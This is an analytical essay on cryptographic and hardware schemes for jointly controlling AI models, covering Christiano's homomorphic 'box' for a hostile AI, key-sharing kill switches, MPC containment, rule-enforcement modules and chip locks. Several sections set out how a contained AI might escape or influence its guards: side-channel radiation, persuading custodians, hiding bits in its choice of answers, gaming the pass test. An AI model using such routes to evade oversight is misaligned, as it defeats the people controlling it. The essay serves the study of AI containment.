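The most developed recent version of model splitting comes from Pluralis Research, a company that wants large groups of strangers to train models together over the internet. Its aim is commercial, since participants will contribute computing power only if the finished model can earn them money, and it cannot if any of them can take a copy. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) set a demanding standard for such a model, under which no group should be able to extract a usable version with less computing power than training one from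 scratch would take.

Each participant holds only a few consecutive layers, but someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes how to prevent this by regularly changing the weights without changing what the model does. For example, if one participant multiplies the input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 7, the model multiplies by 42. The two participants pick a random number, say 2. One doubles the 6 to 12, the other halves the 7 to 3.5, and both delete the 2. The model still multiplies by 42, but a thief who copied the 6 before the change and the 3.5 afterwards would have a model that multiplies by 21.

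A thief could easily correct a single number, so in a real model the participants use a random table of numbers and its inverse instead. For a model with a billion weights, the table has about 4 million entries. Participants must also wait before rejoining, so that nobody can collect pieces from consecutive periods and work out the change between them.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two open models, with about half a billion and one billion weights, and the models' predictions stayed almost exactly the same. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3% and used 10% more memory. They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older model, while changing the weights, and the results matched those of ordinary training.

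They then combined layers from different periods of the billion-weight model. The result predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch to the same standard. This is encouraging for such a low-overhead method, but it falls short of the standard set in 2024 and, like the earlier 40%, is only an upper limit. Long and colleagues also describe a way to realign the pieces directly, which would take very little computing power, but they argue that the conditions it requires are impractical and that the protocol can easily prevent them.

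The method would protect two rivals less than it protects a large group. It assumes that most participants are honest and that any attacker has only a small part of the total computing power, but each of two rival states would have about half. If Bob kept his old weights, he would have a version to match a copy of Alice's layers stolen at any time. Changing the weights would still stop an outside spy who stole Alice's layers in March and Bob's in June. Long and colleagues have so far only simulated the system on a single machine and have not tested it against real networks or attackers.

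It also lacks a veto. Several participants hold copies of each layer so the model keeps running when some drop out. This is sensible for a network of volunteers, but it means no single participant can stop the model by leaving. To get a veto, rivals would have to give each layer to only one of them and accept that a power cut in either country would also stop the model.

Finally, Long and colleagues warn that nobody can inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which rules out some safety evaluations and could help people who want to run a harmful AI service beyond the reach of any authority. Holding a model under MPC or homomorphic encryption creates part of the same problem. Researchers who wanted to check it for signs of dangerous behaviour would need the consent of every keyholder. Unless the rivals agreed to reveal the weights, the researchers would also have to work under encryption,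 which would slow their tests as much as any other use of the model.

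## The case that encryption can hold a system more capable than its keyholders

Encryption makes an AI system hard to inspect, but it might also make the system safe to run without inspection. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using homomorphic encryption to contain an AI that was far more intelligent than its makers and possibly hostile to them. He pointed out that such encryption hides the AI from everyone outside and also prevents it from affecting anything outside. If rivals shared such a system, the encryption would protect them from it as well as from each other.

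### Running a hostile AI under encryption

Christiano imagined that someone had designed Hal, a self-improving AI clever enough to build a "friendly" AI, one that people could rely on to act in humanity's interests. But Hal itself might be dangerous. Running it on an ordinary computer and ignoring everything except a finished design would not be safe enough, because every computer gives off heat and radiation, and nobody knows what a superintelligence might do with them.

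The operators therefore encrypt Hal's program and all the data it needs. A computer runs the encrypted program with the public key alone, while the private key, which is needed for decryption, is kept elsewhere. Hal can think and study the data as usual, but everything it writes comes out encrypted. Later, the operators destroy Hal and keep its encrypted output. Without decrypting this output, they test whether it contains the code of a friendly AI. The test produces a single encrypted bit, and they decrypt only that bit.

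If the bit means "fail", they do nothing more. If it means "pass", they run the new AI, also under encryption, and decrypt only its message, so nobody ever reads anything that Hal wrote.

Christiano's argument that Hal cannot get out is a reduction, the usual form of proof in cryptography. He shows that an escape would amount to breaking the encryption. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to encrypt Hal or a harmless program of the same length. If the encryption is secure, nobody without the private key can identify the program noticeably more often than by guessing, even with all the computing power anyone could realistically assemble. Now suppose Hal could do something detectable while it ran, such as overheating the computer or taking over the building's network. A spy without the key could then break the encryption by running the encrypted program, watching for the effect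 and identifying the program correctly every time. So if the encryption is secure, Hal has no such effect.

This is why the heat and radiation stop mattering. They depend on the bits the computer is processing, and those bits look the same whether the program is Hal or something harmless.

The argument also does not depend on how intelligent Hal is. Secure encryption has to withstand every attack that uses a feasible amount of computing, including those no human has thought of, and running Hal is one such attack. Intelligence helps an attacker find a shortcut if one exists, but it does not make a random key easier to guess. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) calculated that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor that tried one key per core in every clock cycle.

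### What the box depends on

Homomorphic encryption, unlike a plain random key, might be breakable by a shortcut. Its security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One of these problems, learning with errors, asks for the unknowns in a set of equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. It is easy to solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, but with hundreds of unknowns and a small random error in every answer, nobody knows a fast method. Nobody has proved that no fast method exists, and such a proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, by fprox, discusses a reported advance against lattice problems that would have affected homomorphic encryption too, but the report did not hold up.

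Hal must also be kept from getting the private key. A computer that uses the key gives off traces of it as radiation, and Christiano worried that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from detailed sensor data. He suggested handling the key on a quantum computer, or "shredding" it and using some new cryptographic method to reveal the final message.

Even perfect encryption can leak in this way. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023) describes the 131-B2, a machine the US Army and Navy used during the Second World War. It added a random key to each message, a mathematically unbreakable method called the one-time pad. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope some distance away jumped whenever the machine ran, and that the spikes revealed the message. The engineers tried to make the spikes identical or simultaneous, but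 neither worked.

Finally, the test must never pass a dangerous design. If it wrongly rejects a good one, the operators have only wasted a run. A test that wrongly accepted one design in a billion would be excellent for screening designs chosen at random, but it could be useless against Hal, because Hal could search for a dangerous design that passes.

### Could anyone certify what a hostile AI had built?

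Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, disputed this last assumption in the comments on Christiano's post. The box is useful in the way Christiano described only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and can prove that an AI it designs is friendly, but cannot yet build a friendly AI directly. Yudkowsky thought this combination very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind would show that a fairly simple AI, built by people with good intentions, kept those intentions each time it modified itself. Proving that a finished AI handed over by an enemy was friendly would take much stronger methods, and he expected anyone who had them to be able to build a friendly AI without Hal's help.

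Christiano replied that people were very unlikely to learn how to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much a superintelligence could help by writing the proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and a computer can do it mechanically. People could require Hal to submit its design with a list of steps leading from a program already known to be friendly to the new one, and the test would only have to check each step. People would still need a formal language for stating what "friendly" means, and Christiano conceded that developing one might be as hard as the original problem.

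Developments since 2010 support the order of events Christiano expected, because companies have built very capable AI systems without knowing how to guarantee that they are friendly. But nobody has written the formal definition that his test requires, so Yudkowsky's doubt about certifying a whole mind still stands.

The box has more limited uses that avoid the problem. Christiano added a note to his post explaining that operators could ask any question with a single correct answer that a computer can check. For example, they could ask for the two prime factors of 8,051, smaller one first. The test multiplies the two numbers the AI returns, and only 83 and 97 pass. The AI can give or withhold that answer, but it cannot choose the wording.

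Most useful questions have many good answers, so an AI can influence people through its choice among them. If 1,024 vaccine designs would pass the test, the AI's choice of one can carry ten bits of information. Even a pass-or-fail result carries one bit, so the information adds up over repeated questions. Christiano returned to the problem in December 2010 in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which imagines a brilliant genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a filter the owner chooses.

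### Dividing the key among custodians

The scheme has a human weakness too, because the private key that decrypts the pass-or-fail bit can also decrypt the output that failed. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that somebody might look at a rejected output out of curiosity. A thief, or an official acting on a government's orders, could also look at it.

Dividing the private key would stop any one person from reading the rejected answer. With a 6-of-9 threshold, six keyholders would have to agree to decrypt it. They could still decrypt the single bit jointly without assembling the key.

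*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on LessWrong, extends shared custody to everything the AI reads and writes. Developers would train and run the AI under a form of homomorphic encryption in which the same secret key both encrypts and decrypts. Without that key, nobody could give the AI information it could understand or make sense of its replies. A group of anonymous custodians would hold shares of the key and watch the AI's inputs and outputs for signs of bad behaviour. The program that combined the shares would run under indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but reveals as little as possible about its contents. This is meant to keep the whole key hidden even while it is in use.

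Custodians who saw something alarming would destroy their shares. If any k of n custodians can use the key, then destroying n − k + 1 shares disables it permanently. Under a 6-of-9 rule, four custodians can do this, because only five shares would remain. A higher threshold makes the AI harder to misuse and easier to disable, but also easier to lose by accident. Under an 8-of-9 rule, losing two shares, such as one to a fire and one to a forgotten password, would disable the key.

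Hedderich, who described a nearly identical scheme, imagined the extreme case in which every person on Earth holds one share and every share is needed. Anyone who disliked what the AI was doing could end it by deleting their share. Such an AI would not last a day, because even one person in a million wanting to stop it would be about 8,000 people, and a single share lost by accident would also end it.

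A commenter on the kill-switch proposal objected that a physical switch in the server room, with keys held by several people, would do nearly the same job. That may be right for a company guarding against its own AI. The proposal's author replied that encryption also makes stolen weights useless, because an AI trained under encryption can work only with inputs encrypted under the same key. The difference between encryption and a switch matters more between rival states, because the state that owns the server room can disconnect a switch but cannot restore key shares that custodians in other countries have destroyed. However, the custodians must destroy every copy of their shares, and they cannot prove to each other that they have done so.

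The kill switch lacks much of the protection in Christiano's design, because its custodians read the AI's answers as part of their normal work, whereas his operators read nothing until an automatic test has approved it. The proposal's author agreed with another commenter that people would be the weakest link, since a system that can talk to its guards may be able to persuade them. The author also listed as drawbacks the difficulty of recognising harmful behaviour and the delay from sending every question and answer through a group of people. The scheme therefore protects better against theft, or against one custodian acting alone, than against an AI that is good at deceiving people.

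### A box that no single party owns

Whoever controlled a perfectly secure box would have enormous power. *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, a 2024 LessWrong post now titled *FHE Can't Save Us* (FHE is fully homomorphic encryption), argues that this could be as dangerous as an AI with bad goals. The people with the decryption keys and the test would decide whether and when to release a superintelligence, and even well-meaning people should not have that much power.

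The post outlines a decentralised box as a remedy. Several parties, such as representatives of different nations, would each hold a share of the decryption key. They would encrypt the programs for training, aligning and testing the AI, and divide the inputs among themselves. The computation would run under MPC, so that no party saw all of it. If the AI passed the safety tests and enough parties agreed, they could decrypt it. If it failed, they would delete it and learn only that it had failed. The same parties could supply both the keys and the computers, or separate groups could. Separate groups would be harder to organise, but winning over one group would not give anyone control of the whole system.

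This is the most complete form of joint control. A government that seized a data centre would get only encrypted data, one that bribed a keyholder would get only one share, and no government could skip the safety tests by itself. Training has to happen inside the box. Christiano's Hal was a program that nobody had yet run, but modern AI systems acquire their abilities during training, so a system encrypted afterwards would already have run unencrypted.

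However, decrypting an AI that has passed would again expose its weights to copying, so rivals would do better to follow Christiano and decrypt only the AI's messages.

### Whether anyone would pay for it

The same post that describes the decentralised box concludes that nobody will build one in time. It estimates that homomorphic encryption multiplies the computation required by between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and that MPC would multiply this again by about 100. Special chips might reduce the first multiplier to between 10 and 100 after several breakthroughs, but they would take years to produce, while ordinary AI hardware continued to improve.

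Christiano supposed that Hal might need a couple of hours. Two hours of ordinary computing would become about 12 weeks if it took 1,000 times as long, and 228 years if it took 1,000,000 times as long. Adding the factor of 100 for MPC would turn the 12 weeks into nearly 23 years. More computers could shorten the wait, but they would cost more.

Measurements broadly support the estimate for encryption, since the slowdown of about 12,000 times in the previous section falls within that range, even with the main weights left unencrypted. But the post's formula, in which the computation required doubles with each additional sequential step, is wrong. With the post's typical security setting, it implies that a calculation of 100 steps would need more than 10^38 operations, which no computer could perform, yet researchers have run all of Llama-3-8B under homomorphic encryption. In practice, refreshing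 the encrypted data at intervals keeps the computation roughly proportional to the number of steps.

Keyholders can also avoid the extra factor of 100 for MPC. If they share a decryption key, one machine can do the main computation, and they need MPC only at the beginning and end. Jadoul, van Leeuwen and Zajonc (2025) describe a general framework for this combination, with protection against servers that collude with some of the parties. The optimists can therefore reasonably plan for a slowdown in the thousands rather than the hundreds of millions, though that is still far too slow for training a leading model.

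The post's economic objection would remain even if encryption became much faster. Companies build AI systems to sell access to them, and the box restricts access. Even if encryption made computation only ten times more expensive, a $100 million training run would cost $1 billion inside the box, while competitors could spend $1 billion on training a better model.

Governments might pay a price that companies would refuse, since states already spend heavily on weapons they hope never to use. But each government would have to believe that the other was not training an unencrypted model elsewhere at a thousandth of the cost, and encrypting one AI gives no information about any others.

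### Security without unsolved mathematics

Other work has tried to remove the assumption about lattices. In December 2023, Terrisse planned a box with perfect secrecy, the same unconditional security that Shamir's shares have. It would use a scheme by Min Liang that works only on quantum computers, and Terrisse expected it to make programs at most three times slower. Terrisse wanted a computer to check the proof, but still put the chance that such a box would hold a superintelligence at only about 5%, because people might build it with flaws.

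The flaw was in the scheme. Four months later, Terrisse showed in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* that the scheme leaked information about the hidden data to the machine running the program. For example, an instruction might flip one bit if another bit is 1. If the encrypted data doesn't change when the machine carries out that instruction, the other bit must have been 0. Terrisse repaired the scheme for some types of quantum operation, but not for enough to run every program.

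Perfectly secret schemes also face a general trade-off between how many functions they can compute and how efficient they can be, which Newman (2018) reviews in *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*. Roughly, if an encrypted question reveals nothing at all, it could be any question, so the reply has to contain the answers to all of them. For a 30-bit question, that is over a billion answers. *Privacy and correctness trade-offs for information-theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (2023) adds that a client who wants to hide data and an accountant who wants to hide a method cannot both have perfect privacy. A fast, perfectly secret box on a single machine therefore looks out of reach, even with a quantum computer.

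Terrisse's *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (July 2026) replaces homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation (MPC) among three parties. Two groups of cryptographers discovered suitable protocols in the 1980s. If the parties follow the protocol and don't pool what they know, each sees only random numbers, so none of them could learn about the hidden program even with unlimited computing power. Christiano's argument then holds without the unproved assumption. If the program could make one party's computer explode, the explosion would give that party information about the program, which the protocol rules out.

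Multiplication shows why three parties are needed. In the example of Shamir's method, three keyholders had the shares 59, 76 and 93 of the secret 42, and the shares 13, 16 and 19 of the secret 10. Each multiplies their own two shares and removes multiples of 97, which gives 88, 52 and 21. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, so it takes all three results to find the hidden product. The calculation is 3×88 − 3×52 + 21 = 129, which leaves 32 after subtracting 97. The true product, 420, also leaves 32 when multiples of 97 are removed. To continue the computation without revealing the product, the parties exchange random numbers that turn the parabola back into a line.

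Terrisse cites a theorem that two parties working with single bits cannot do this with perfect secrecy. They can add the bits but not multiply them. Alice and Bob could multiply in the previous section because a dealer had given them prepared random numbers. Two rival states would therefore need to involve someone else. With three parties, each rival would again need to win over only the neutral one. Five parties can withstand collusion between any two, but the rivals would have to find three neutral ones.

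MPC also creates a physical problem that homomorphic encryption does not have. With homomorphic encryption, anyone can watch the machine that runs the encrypted program, as long as the key is elsewhere. Under MPC, each machine's radiation is harmless by itself, but the radiation from two of the three machines together could reveal the program. The proof depends on the parties being separate, so the builders have to keep the machines physically apart. Terrisse notes that researchers have demonstrated hidden signals between computers up to 87.5 metres apart, and recommends placing the machines at least a kilometre apart, perhaps underground and in metal cages that block radio waves. Terrisse adds that such cages do not stop every signal.

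Placing the three sites one kilometre apart would add little delay, since light covers that distance in about three millionths of a second. But the sites would then probably all be in one country, whose government could seize them together. Putting each in a different country would avoid that problem but bring back the long delays of messages between continents.

Terrisse tested the protocol on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules and can in principle imitate any computer. Each step took about a second, three times as long as without the protocol. All three "parties" were lists of numbers inside one program on one computer, so the test involved no network delays. Terrisse did not run an AI model. The version tested also assumed that everyone followed the protocol, although the original designs from the 1980s include extra steps to deal with cheating.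 As the post argues, quarantining a program does not require the lattice assumption. The protocol instead relies on the parties not colluding, and the post leaves open how to decide which results are safe to read.

### Locking the rules instead of the AI

Leaving the AI unencrypted and controlling what it can operate takes much less computation. In Wang and colleagues' Governable AI design, the AI can send commands only to a separate device that stands between it and the machinery, such as a car's steering and brakes. A small program on the device, the rule enforcement module, checks each command against a set of rules and either passes it on, changes it to a safe one or blocks it. If the AI commands a turn too sharp for the car's speed, the module can reduce the turn to the maximum the rules allow.

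The module accepts only rules that carry a valid digital signature. The signing keys stay inside special chips, and the terminals used for signing are offline. Wang and colleagues suggest that a new rule could require signatures from any M of N authorised people. Rival governments could use this to stop either one from loosening the rules alone. The AI runs at full speed because the module only checks commands.

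Wang and colleagues claim that the design would hold against an AI with infinite intelligence and the worst possible intentions. Their proof assumes that people can write rules under which every command that leaves the module is acceptable. It also assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that no two files share the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file). Under these assumptions, the device loads only the genuine module, which loads only the genuine rules, so every command that reaches the machinery is acceptable.

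Most of the difficulty lies in that first assumption. The proof shows that the AI cannot replace good rules, but not how to write them. Good rules may be possible for a car, because engineers can describe dangerous steering and braking in numbers. Nobody knows how to write such rules for an AI that gives military advice or designs other AI systems, where a harmful answer may look just like a helpful one.

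The assumption about signatures is also weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. Trying every key is not the only possible way to break the signature methods they list, although they write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break cryptography only that way. Anyone who found a fast way to factor large numbers could forge RSA signatures, for example, and a large enough quantum computer could forge them with a known method. The design could switch to newer signatures that should resist quantum computers, but those rest on other unproved assumptions.

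The experiments covered much less than the proof. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find routes across simple maps. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on 3×3 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. When the module rejected illegal moves and let it try again, the model succeeded every time. In separate tests, the computer would not load an altered module or rule set, and it blocked an unauthorised program from reaching the controls. The model made ordinary mistakes, and no test had a capable AI try to defeat the module.

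Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware. This is reasonable if the device's owner wants the rules to hold and the danger is an AI that can act only through software. But a government hosting a jointly controlled AI could open the device and connect the AI directly to the machinery without forging any signatures.

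## The case that shared keys bind rivals too little

A government can escape joint control without breaking any cryptography by training another model, using chips that never had a lock, or opening the locked chips in its own data centre. It might also refuse to install the lock for fear that its rival had tampered with the design. Sceptics conclude that shared keys would do little to bind states, but advocates have an answer to each point.

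### How long a locked model stays ahead

A lock on one model's weights does not stop a keyholder from training another model that is just as good, so the lock's value depends on how long that would take. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a rough guide because their developers have to catch up with the leading companies without those companies' weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model, whose owner keeps the weights private, first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,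 used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Some tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions, probably because some developers train towards the public tests. In hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag with a newer model.

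It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures suggest that it is, at least for hacking, but in the analysis of 17 benchmarks it has widened since January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

On this evidence, an outsider would match a locked model in roughly three to ten months. A partner in the project might be quicker, because its engineers would still know which methods had worked and which had failed, even if the weights were encrypted. Know-how also leaks to outsiders. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, listed hacking and insiders among the ways Chinese companies might obtain American training data and algorithmic secrets. It is uncertain how much computing such knowledge saves. Epoch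 AI examined whether companies that follow the leaders need less experimentation, and found that one Chinese company's spending fitted that theory but another's did not.

Makers of open-weight models have also benefited from distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, and they might not be able to do this with a jointly held model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later accused a fourth company, bringing the alleged total to at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to SCSP's think-tank report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

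People disagree about how much distillation helped the Chinese companies. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, and that it greatly shortened development and reduced its cost. They named Claude Fable 5 as a source of training data for Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind at its release. But SCSP cautions that scores alone cannot separate the effects of distillation and good Chinese engineering. The newsletter Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that the campaigns Anthropic reported had a very mixed impact. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), copied answers mostly serve as a starting point, and the big gains come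 later, when the model practises on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) supports both views. A small open model initially solved fewer than 1% of the problems on a test of school mathematics. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3%, while training on the written reasoning of commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. But on a harder test, the model scored 11% after training on questions and answers alone, and only 12% to 16% after training on the commercial models' reasoning.

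A partner with the right to use a jointly held model could record its answers to distill it, without needing fraudulent accounts. If the arrangement hid the partner's questions, the other keyholders could not tell that it was distilling. Encrypted models are slow, which would provide some protection. At the 97 seconds per token that Yu and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B, generating 16 million answers of 500 tokens each would take one chip about 25,000 years, and 10,000 chips two and a half years. A model on protected chips runs at full speed, so its keyholders would have to limit the number of answers instead.

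Catching up is also becoming cheaper, though some well-known numbers exaggerate the drop. Buterin cited a training cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek, but the NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that prices have fallen more steeply for running finished models than for training new ones. Still, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, and Gomes cites a fall in hardware costs of about 30% a year. If both trends continued, a rival could match a $100 million model for about $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two.

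Advocates can accept most of this and still defend shared keys. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying rivals' methods or training on their models' answers mainly helps a company catch up, and that only better methods of its own could put it ahead of the leader. Aarne and Petrie add that new methods also help whoever has the most chips, so an agreement only has to govern the best models at any given time. A joint project that kept training could therefore stay ahead and put each new model under shared keys.

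That reply does not work for rivals who lock up a dangerous model because they want to stop there. Each could have its own equivalent within a year or so. They would also have to limit new training, which would require control of the chips.

### Chips outside the scheme

On the day an agreement took effect, almost none of the world's AI chips would carry the lock. Gomes cites figures that put the United States' share of the world's AI computing cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%, so both countries could begin with large stocks of unlocked chips.

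China could also add to its stock by making or smuggling in more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Smugglers are thought to have brought another 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Gomes notes that in December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or just over 1% of the estimated total smuggled in those two years.

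A state could spread its hidden chips across several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could together do a large training run.

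The usual reply is that leaving the scheme would be slow and hard to hide. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that can make chips even close to the most advanced. Inspectors could track chips from those factories, which Scher and Thiergart think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. For chips that already exist, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records. Owners would then send some of the chips back to have the lock added. Aarne and Petrie concede that a census would miss some chips, particularly if governments told companies to falsify their records.

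Electricity use is another clue. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling, would draw more than 900 times as much and give off that much heat. A satellite could detect the heat but could not distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Intelligence agencies would have to find out what the computers were doing. Aarne and Petrie point to the agencies' record in nuclear arms control, which includes finding the secret Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

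A hidden stock of chips would also lose value if everyone else kept building. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, chips that could match today's largest run could manage only a quarter of next year's largest and a sixteenth of the largest the year after. But if the agreement froze the size of training runs, the hidden chips would become more valuable each year as methods improved. Unlocked chips are therefore a greater threat to a pause than to a joint project that keeps advancing.

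Aarne and Petrie built a simple model to estimate how large a head start would tempt a state to cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two rivals. If either cheats, both race. Winning is worth 1.5, losing is worth nothing, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If p is the cheater's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × p on average. This exceeds 1 only if p is above 74%. They consider it plausible that other states would notice in time to keep the cheater's chances below that.

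The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If victory were worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would prefer defeat to catastrophe, so the real temptation to cheat could be somewhat stronger, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

### The owner of the building

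The locked chips would sit in some country's data centres, where its government could take them apart. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on secure enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. All three required physical access, but the equipment for each cost no more than about $1,000. TEE.fail also let the researchers fake the evidence that an Nvidia AI chip was running in its protected mode. The manufacturers replied that the enclaves were not meant to withstand physical attacks.

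Between rival states, however, the most likely attacker is the owner. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, makes a similar point about location checks. Its 2026 *Summary* says that the security of current chips was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and using it to fake the chip's location.

Ganji (2025) explains in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* that an attacker who listens to a chip may be able to recover a model's weights even while the chip works on encrypted questions. She adds that the right cryptographic countermeasures can stop such attacks and are costly but practical on a large scale.

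The sealed enclosure in the flexHEG design would protect much more of the hardware than today's enclaves do, so the 2025 attacks do not show that it would fail. But nobody has built such an enclosure that both sides would trust, and the strength it needs depends on what it protects.

A state may need to open only one device to steal a model. Protected chips would send the weights to any chip that could prove with its secret key that it was genuine. Someone who extracted one key could pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine chip, receive the weights and copy them. A limit on training is harder to evade, because a large run needs thousands of chips and the limit would have to be disabled on every one. Aarne and Petrie rank forbidden fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and forbidden uses between these two in difficulty, since a few opened chips would be enough to start.

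Suppose that an attempt to open a device succeeds once in 100 times and otherwise ruins the chip. A state could expect to steal a model after ruining about 100 chips, a loss that the operator of a large data centre might write off as ordinary breakdowns. To assemble 20,000 unrestricted chips for a training run, the state would have to try to open about two million.

Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, making cheating detectable as the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do. To detect tampering, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips could record when they were switched off, cameras could watch the racks, inspectors could examine devices at random, and owners could be required to send every broken chip to a trusted facility for destruction.

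These measures are well suited to limiting training but poorly suited to protecting a model. If an inspector finds 500 opened chips and the state needs 20,000 to train, the other side still has time to respond. But an inspector who finds one opened chip cannot bring back model weights already taken from it. Two governments that trusted tamper-evident chips to license training would therefore have much less reason to trust the same chips with a model that neither should be able to copy.

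### Suspicion of the lock itself

A government also has to consider that its rival might use the lock against it. In the summer of 2025 Nvidia was about to resume selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

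Five days after Nvidia said that its chips contained no backdoors, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement saying that the chips did not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that building one in would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to listen in. His argument applies to joint licensing too. Requiring two governments' signatures protects against either government acting alone, but a hacker who finds a flaw in the circuit could bypass that requirement.

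The episode also complicates the hope that money spent on export controls will also fund the parts that joint licensing needs. Every tracking or shut-off feature that Washington requires for its own purposes gives Beijing another reason to distrust the chip. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shut-off is political, since many states would refuse to give anyone such power over them.

Aarne and Petrie take the suspicion seriously, citing two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the NSA of planting subtle weaknesses. Publishing a design helps, and open projects such as OpenTitan already develop security chips this way. But a subtle weakness can survive publication, so the most suspicious states might insist on designing the lock together from the beginning and justifying every choice to each other. Engineers can check a processor's logic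 and software fairly rigorously. Physical defences are much harder to check, so Aarne and Petrie expect the enclosure would need the closest collaboration.

If rivals who cannot collaborate pair a security processor from each bloc in the same device, a backdoor in one processor achieves nothing unless the other has a matching flaw. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. The extra cost might be modest. For example, security might add 10% to the price of a chip instead of 5%. However, requiring both processors to agree makes the devices easier to stop, so the arrangement protects the supply of computing less well than it protects the rules. If one bloc secretly programmed its processor to disagree on a certain date, every device would lock.

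If the pair sat inside nested enclosures, one from each bloc, an intruder who knew a secret way through one would still have to get past the other. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, and it would have good reason to make them strong because it wants those chips to stay locked. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs build each other's processors, because a bloc might hide a flaw in its rival's processors that let it restrict them.

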